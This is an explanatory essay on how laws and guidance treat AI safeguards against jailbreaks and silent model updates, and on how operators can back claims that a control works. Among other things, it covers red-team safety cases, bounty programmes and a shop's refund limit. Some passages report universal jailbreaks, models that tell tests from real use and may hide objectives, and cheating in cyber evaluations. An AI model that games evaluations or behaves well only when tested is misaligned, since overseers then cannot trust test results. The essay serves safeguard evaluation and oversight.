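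Signatories promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with jailbreaking given as an example. They must evaluate how well the safeguards work and send the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. If a deliberate change to the model could materially undermine that explanation, they must update the report before releasing the change. They must also involve independent evaluators in many cases, and publish summaries when needed to assess or reduce the risks.

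Under this code, a company that loosened a biological-weapons classifier would have to consider whether its earlier safety argument still applied. But the code does not define "sufficiently robust" numerically. Because its duties concern systemic risks, it also does not require a provider to check whether an update has weakened an operator's $100 refund limit.

The code also requires companies to allocate responsibility for these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Clear roles could help with failures that no jailbreak test would find. For example, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers weren't running on contractors' exchanges for 11 months.

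### American guidance and the evidence behind claims

NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) recommends red teaming against prompt injection and other attacks, checking that fine-tuning hasn't compromised safety controls, and regularly verifying that security measures still work. NIST's broader risk framework recommends involving independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system.

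*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which NIST issued as a second draft in January 2025, covers models that could help someone cause serious harm. It advises developers to assess before release whether people could get around the safeguards, to look for misuse after release and to share information about the risks. This is good guidance for a company that wants to test its controls properly, but it sets no pass mark. The government's June order against Fable 5 relied on export controls rather than on this guidance.

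The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces a binding requirement that companies have a reasonable basis for objective advertising claims before making them. Under its 1984 policy, the amount of evidence needed depends on factors such as the type of claim, the harm if it is false and the cost of testing. A company that advertises a particular level of proof must have at least that much.

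The FTC applied this rule to claims about circumvention in its case against IntelliVision, which sold facial-recognition software. The company had claimed that nobody could trick its system with a photo or video of a face. In a complaint announced in December 2024, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for this claim and for its claims about accuracy and bias. The company settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

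The FTC's order, which became final in January 2025, barred IntelliVision from making claims about how well its software detects such tricks unless it had competent and reliable tests at the time. Qualified people had to run the tests objectively. IntelliVision also had to record the methods, the results, the number and source of the images, and any information that contradicted the results.

The same reasoning would apply to a company that advertises a chatbot as "jailbreak-proof". If it repeats the claim after replacing the model, tests of the old model may no longer be a reasonable basis for it. But the rule governs what companies claim, so it doesn't require a company that says nothing about jailbreaks to resist them. It may also encourage vague wording, since "blocks 99% of attacks" is easier to disprove than X's "technological measures". The FTC can demand a company's evidence during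 an investigation, but customers have no automatic right to it.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed official approach to updates. Normally, the maker of a medical device may need new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has let makers get approval for a predetermined change control plan along with the device. They can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

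The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, final guidance from December 2024 that the agency reissued in August 2025, divides the plan into three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes the maker intends to make.
2. A protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests, the results that count as acceptable and how the update reaches users.
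3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

For example, the maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans could plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The plan would state how many scans the retrained version must be tested on and the lowest acceptable detection rate. If the retrained version falls short, the maker records the failure and does not release that version. The FDA reviews the plan beforehand, but the maker doesn't normally send it the test results for approval before each release.

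The shop could write a similar plan for switching to a newer model version from the same provider, with the prompt, tools and refund function unchanged. The shop would run saved requests through both versions and give a fixed number of testers a fixed time to obtain an unapproved refund. It might accept the new version only if no tester succeeded and the 95% interval for the change in the failure rate ruled out a rise of 0.5 percentage points or more.

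The plan would reject the update in the earlier comparison of 1,000 requests, where the interval extended to a rise of 1.7 points, and nobody could relax the standard after seeing the result. The plan would also show the shop that 1,000 requests are too few. If d is the share of cases in which the versions differ and δ is the largest acceptable rise, the required number of requests is approximately

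n = d(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Here 1.96 sets the 95% interval, and 0.84 gives an equally good new version an 80% chance of passing. With d = 0.02, as in that comparison, and δ = 0.005, the shop needs about 6,300 requests.

The comparison with medical devices is limited because the stroke software's maker decides when to retrain it, while the shop doesn't control every change to the system it uses. Even if the shop has pinned the model, the provider can change its own filters or hidden instructions without telling the shop, and no plan can trigger a test of a change the shop doesn't know about.

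The FDA also expects each change to be specific and the maker to be able to test its effects. Retraining for a new scanner is specific, but a new language model can change tone, tool use, refusals and how closely it follows the prompt, all at once. The shop can still write an acceptance test for unapproved refunds, which are easy to count, but it would struggle to write one for "never gives a customer misleading advice".

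Attackers adapt to the software, unlike brain scans, so a plan can set the testers' skills, tools and hours in advance but not their attacks. Separate US rules require makers of internet-connected medical devices to plan for security vulnerabilities, so these makers need both kinds of plan.

### What a silent update would escape

| Text | Must withstand circumvention? | New test after a change? | Who outside sees the evidence? |
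|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules, from 2027–28 | Yes, to an "appropriate" level | After a substantial modification | Authorities on request, sometimes an outside assessor |
| EU nudification ban | Yes, if the circumvention is foreseeable | Not explicitly, but misuse must be corrected | Authorities on request |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for systemic risks | If the change could undermine the safety argument | AI Office, often independent evaluators |
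| NIST guidance | Recommended | Recommended | Voluntary |
| FTC rule on claims | Only if the company claims it | If the old evidence no longer supports the claim | FTC during an investigation |
| FDA change plan | Under separate security rules | Yes, as the plan specifies | FDA reviews the plan |

If the provider changed its hidden instructions and the shop's assistant stopped obeying the refund rule in its prompt, none of these texts would reliably expose the failure. The shop falls outside the EU's high-risk rules, and the code of practice doesn't cover its refunds. The FTC could act if the shop had advertised the control, but probably only after someone noticed the failure.

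The result would be different for a recruitment tool after December 2027. If a silent update made the tool ignore its rule about age, its provider could breach the duty to keep performance consistent. The provider would also have to monitor the tool in use, which could reveal the failure, but a provider that monitored only average accuracy could miss it.

The Act requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information, technical access and other assistance it will give. The agreement could include notice of every change to the model, its filters and its hidden instructions, but the Act doesn't list such notice as a required term.

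A company that turns a general AI system into a high-risk one can also demand that the original provider share information about known failures and give it access for testing. The provider doesn't have to comply if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

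## What evidence should stand behind a claim that a control works?

Few laws prescribe a test, so a company that says its control works usually chooses its own evidence. The most detailed public advice on choosing it comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which published general principles in February 2025 and a worked example in May. The institute's list of its red-team posts up to 23 November 2026 shows no later edition of either. Both documents deal with severe misuse, such as help with weapons, but much of their reasoning also applies to the shop's $100 refund limit.

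### From a rule to a testable claim

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advise developers to work in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, who might try to get past them, and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. Some block harmful output, some keep dangerous users out, and some keep the others effective over time.
3. Collect evidence, for example from red teaming, fixed datasets and automated attacks. Third parties should gather some of it or assess what the developer has gathered.
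4. Plan regular reassessments, because people will find new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim, and show the reasoning to outsiders who can criticise it.

The first step is to restate the policy as a claim that a test could disprove. For example, the instruction "Refunds over $100 need staff approval" can be restated as a result: "No customer can get more than $100 back on an order without a staff approval record." A single order with more than $100 refunded and no approval record would disprove that claim.

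The steps don't determine how much evidence is enough. The institute's example addresses that question with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes inability cases, which are based on the model being unable to do the harmful thing, from control cases, which are based on safeguards for a model that can do it. The institute's example is a control case.

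### The example safety case

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine a developer whose assistant could help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer claims that, with its safeguards in place, the assistant doesn't raise the expected harm above a threshold T, measured, for example, in deaths or financial damage per year.

The threat is a novice who has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who works on the attempt for more than two weeks. Experts must also conclude that the assistant could push the risk above T only by helping such novices along one particular route.

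To test the safeguards, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the model to answer them. The developer tracks how many requests each tester gets answered as the tester spends more time on evasion. Each answer scores between 0 (useless) and 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's).

Bans would interrupt this test, so a second team separately measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. The developer adds that time whenever the system would have banned a tester.

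The testers need a reason to succeed, because otherwise a low success rate might only reflect a lack of effort. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying them large sums for getting past the safeguards, dropping those who do much worse than the others, and choosing people who own no shares in the developer.

The developer then converts the testers' time into an estimate of harm. If attackers make *a* attempts a year and each success does damage *D*, the annual risk is

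R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Experts estimate p(t) for a world without the assistant and for one with an unguarded assistant. The red team's results supply the third case:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is how many a novice would make per day, and E(r) is the time needed to evade the safeguards for all r requests. A guarded assistant therefore gives the attacker the same chance of success, but later. The risk the assistant adds is R with the guarded assistant minus R without any assistant.

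Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker needs 100 answers and makes five requests a day, so the project takes 20 days with an unguarded assistant. Evading the safeguards adds 60 days, for a total of 80, and the project takes 200 days without an assistant. Of 40 people who start each year, half would persist for 20 days, 5% for 80 days and 1% for 200. If one in ten of those who finish succeeds, the expected number of successes per year is 2 with the unguarded assistant, 0.2 with the guarded one and 0.04 with none. The safeguards prevent 90% of the successes, but the guarded assistant still adds 0.16 a year compared with no assistant. If each success would kill thousands of people, that increase could be far above T.

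The red team keeps working after release, and it can search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them, as an attacker could. If the estimated risk is heading above T, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary, but they check it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross T because attackers still need time to finish their projects. An unapproved refund takes minutes, so the shop would need a limit that applies before the money leaves.

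Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and red teaming can measure only one of them, E(r). Experts have to estimate how many people would attempt a rare crime and how long they would persist. If two experts' estimates of the number of attempts differ tenfold, so do their risk estimates, however carefully the red team worked. The calculation is still useful because it shows which guess the decision depends on. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as one possible way to link test results to release decisions.

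OpenAI has since adopted safety cases for its own models. Its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced them and required one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The September guidelines concern training runs, so an operator can't treat them as evidence about its own prompt or classifier.

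### What a quiet bounty shows

Clymer and colleagues suggest that a bounty programme could supply the continuing tests. The AI Security Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined this idea in the institute's *From bugs to bypasses* (2025). The paper covers bounty programmes, which pay people who report a way past a safeguard, and disclosure programmes, which give people a channel for such reports. The two organisations' advice drew partly on the institute's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents, according to Professional Security.

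Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the advice that developers should define what counts as success, deal with known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. The two agencies warned that sorting through reports can be expensive and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

A report that the developer can reproduce is strong evidence of a weakness. Silence is harder to interpret, because it depends on how many people are looking and whether they would tell the developer. If n people search, each finds a bypass with probability f, and each finder reports it with probability d, the chance of receiving no reports is

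(1 − fd)ⁿ

If 200 people each had a 1% chance of finding a bypass, and each person who found one had a 30% chance of reporting it, the developer would receive no reports about 55% of the time. On average, two people would find a working bypass.

There are good reasons to think d can be low. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that 36% of 264 AI vendors offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. An outsider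 who saw no announcement from xAI would have learned nothing about whether its safeguards worked.

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks related to weapons. But researchers have to be admitted and sign a confidentiality agreement, and the companies grade the reports using criteria the researchers can't see. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Some researchers refuse to sign, and the public can't find out how many successful jailbreaks the others find.

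Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it at a time agreed with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. But the channel doesn't pay for submissions, so a lack of reports might mean that skilled people are spending their time elsewhere.

A test that finds no jailbreak is only limited evidence that none exists. FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, also report a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

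A bounty that has turned up no bypass is more informative if the developer publishes how many people took part, how long they worked, what they could earn and which reports it rejected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports and publish the number of jailbreaks and how long they took to fix. That would raise d and let outsiders estimate it. Without such figures, the lack of reported bypasses in a company's programme doesn't show that nobody has found one.

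### What testing can't establish

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) raise the broader objection that behavioural tests cannot verify some claims, no matter how many testers take part or how skilled they are.

Their main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose one model has such an objective but recognises tests and behaves well in them, while another model has none. Both produce the same clean record. In terms of probability:

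odds after testing = odds before testing × P(clean record | hidden objective) / P(clean record | no hidden objective)

If both models would certainly pass, the fraction is 1. Another thousand clean tests would leave the odds exactly where they were.

The possibility is plausible, since Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models distinguished tests from real use. It affects the example safety case, which assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in service. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues based that assumption partly on their judgement that models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a task differs from hiding an objective, but it's a reason to recheck the assumption for each new model.

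Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the test under comparable conditions, or if the evidence from the test doesn't support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. A company makes the second kind of fragile claim if it reports "no jailbreak in 1,000 hours" and concludes that its model is safe.

They limit the objection by accepting that behavioural testing is often adequate for what they call decomposable claims. These break down into specific properties a tester can check, such as limits on bias, robustness under specified conditions, and whether a model has a particular ability. They propose the form "The model reliably Φ in context C", where Φ is a behaviour that an independent verifier can check on test cases the developer hasn't seen. An example is "The assistant obtains staff approval for refunds above $100 when customers contact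 it by chat".

Defenders of testing reply that regulators approve aircraft and medical devices on probabilistic evidence, without proof that failure is impossible. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions the products face. Their answer is particularly strong when people attack the system, because attackers look for inputs the testers missed.

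An operator can restore some of those limits by design. The refund function holds an unapproved $240 payment whether or not the model has a hidden objective. The shop can also read the function and list every route to its money, so it has evidence of how the control works as well as how it behaved in a test. Nobody can inspect a classifier's weights in the same way and say what it will miss.

For claims about the model itself, Seth and Sankarapu want evidence from inside it, including probes, experiments that disable parts of the network, and comparisons of the model before and after safety training. They concede that these methods aren't mature enough to close the gap, and that a probe can give repeatable results without detecting the real cause of a behaviour. Since probes can stop working when a model's weights change, this evidence would also need to be collected again after updates.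 They say they would substantially revise their position if, over two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release from behaviour alone.

### A graded standard

There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* by the research organisation GovAI. GovAI recommends reporting how easily people can bypass the safeguards, how the model performs when they do, and how often harmless requests are blocked. It also recommends assessing each major deployment separately, since a company may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms. For system prompts, Neumann and colleagues ask for version records, the reasons for each change, and new tests whenever the prompt or its setting changes.

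These proposals and the evidence on attacks and updates suggest six things a claim should include. The two levels of evidence are inferred from that material and don't come from a published standard.

| Item | Basic evidence | Stronger evidence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and threat | The forbidden result and who might seek it | The attacker's skill, money, time and access | Published by the AI Security Institute and Clymer and colleagues |
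| Versions | The exact model, prompt, classifier and code | Every platform and access level too | Published in part by GovAI and Neumann and colleagues; naming every component is an inference |
| Adaptive testing | One person revises attacks for a stated number of hours | Skilled, paid outsiders, with success shown against effort | Stronger version published by Clymer and colleagues; basic version inferred |
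| False refusals | A count on ordinary requests | Separate rates for the users most likely to suffer | Count published by GovAI; separate rates for users inferred |
| Independent repetition | Someone who didn't build the control repeats the test | An outside body repeats it and publishes any result | Stronger version proposed by Seth and Sankarapu; basic version inferred |
| Expiry | The claim lapses when a component changes | It also lapses after a set period or a new attack | Regular reassessment published by the AI Security Institute; automatic expiry inferred |

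A claim that a control works must name every component because some failures aren't caused by the weights. xAI blamed Grok's extremist posts in July 2025 on old instructions in the model's input, so a claim that named only the model would still have seemed valid.

Automatic expiry is the hardest item to defend. Providers often make changes that operators don't hear about, so a strict rule could leave every claim permanently out of date. Under a workable rule, a claim gives the dates of the test, lapses when the operator learns of a change, and has a fixed end date to cover unannounced changes. The operator doesn't have to repeat every check after a change. If only the prompt has changed, the shop can keep its inspection of the payment code and rerun the tests that involve the model.

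A test with a stated budget isn't usefully adaptive if the testers choose poor attacks. In a November 2026 case study, the AI Security Institute found that how evaluators select attacks can make tests of monitors misleading. A claim that a control works should therefore describe how the testers chose and revised their attacks, as well as how long they spent.

Independent repetition depends on access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous. OpenAI has started to address this by bringing in Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026). The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Its value as evidence will depend on whether the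 assessors can publish results that OpenAI dislikes.

### Two claims about the refund limit

Suppose the shop has put refunds, store credit and discount codes behind one payment service, and has tested the result. It could support this claim:

> From 2 to 13 November 2026, ten paid testers with ordinary customer accounts each spent eight hours trying to get more than $100 back on one order without a staff approval record. They knew the rule and could revise their attempts after each reply. None succeeded. During the same period, the assistant wrongly refused or held 12 of 2,000 ordinary refund requests (0.6%). Two programmers who had not written the payment service confirmed that the assistant can move money only through that service. This claim applies to the model, prompt and payment code listed below, and lapses when any of them changes or on 13 May 2027, whichever comes first. It does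 not cover deceiving staff, stolen staff accounts or undeserved refunds within the limit.

The tests alone would be weak evidence. With no successes among ten testers, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar people who could succeed is about 26%, and the shop would need about 60 testers, all failing, to bring it below 5%. The code inspection provides most of the support because it explains why the attempts failed. If the limit existed only in the system prompt, all ten testers could still fail, but the shop would have no comparable reason to expect the next person to fail.

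The programmers' check is a form of independent review, but nobody outside the shop has repeated the attacks, so the shop has less than the basic evidence on this point.

The same work wouldn't support this claim:

> Our AI assistant cannot be tricked into paying unauthorised refunds.

"Cannot" covers every future attacker and every future version of the system. "Tricked" covers a customer lying about a broken $90 machine and getting a refund that the function correctly allows. "Unauthorised" could also cover a payment that a deceived employee approved. The shop hasn't tested either case, and an attacker could succeed in one of them even if the payment service worked perfectly.

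Nobody has a list of all refund attacks to draw a fair sample from, so replacing "cannot" with "blocks 99.9% of refund attacks" wouldn't solve the problem.

### How much a small operator should show

The full standard would be excessive for many rules. If the shop's prompt tells the assistant to discuss only orders and deliveries, a failure might produce an off-topic answer, such as a recipe. A few dozen saved messages, an hour of deliberate attempts to break the rule and a note of the versions tested would be enough. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* come with a "lightweight template", but it is for developers of frontier models, and a small shop would need something shorter.

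An operator of any size can write down the scope, the versions and the expiry conditions in perhaps an hour, and doing so prevents much of the overclaiming in the second example. Adaptive testing and independent repetition are expensive, so how much of each an operator pays for should depend on the possible harm.

For a much smaller shop that pays about ten refunds a day, hiring ten testers for eight hours each at $50 an hour would cost $4,000. If its payment service stops paying refunds after $500 in a day and the owner checks the payments every morning, a successful trick can cost about $500 before anyone notices. The shop would do better to install the cap and have one employee spend an afternoon attacking the system. It could then claim that its losses are limited, which is easier to support than a claim that nobody can get past the assistant.

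A company that sells the same assistant to 10,000 such shops needs stronger evidence, because a single attack might work on all of them and cost their owners $5 million in a day. The seller should pay skilled attackers to test the assistant and outsiders to repeat the tests, then give each shop the results for the version it uses. The shops would still have to test anything they had changed, such as the prompt or the tools.

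A small organisation can also run a high-stakes system. The UK Government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* includes charities, local authorities and small businesses among its intended readers. A charity with three employees might offer a chat assistant to people at risk of suicide, and someone could die if a rule failed. If the charity can't afford stronger evidence and no supplier can provide it, it should limit the assistant to tasks such as giving opening hours and have people answer everything else.
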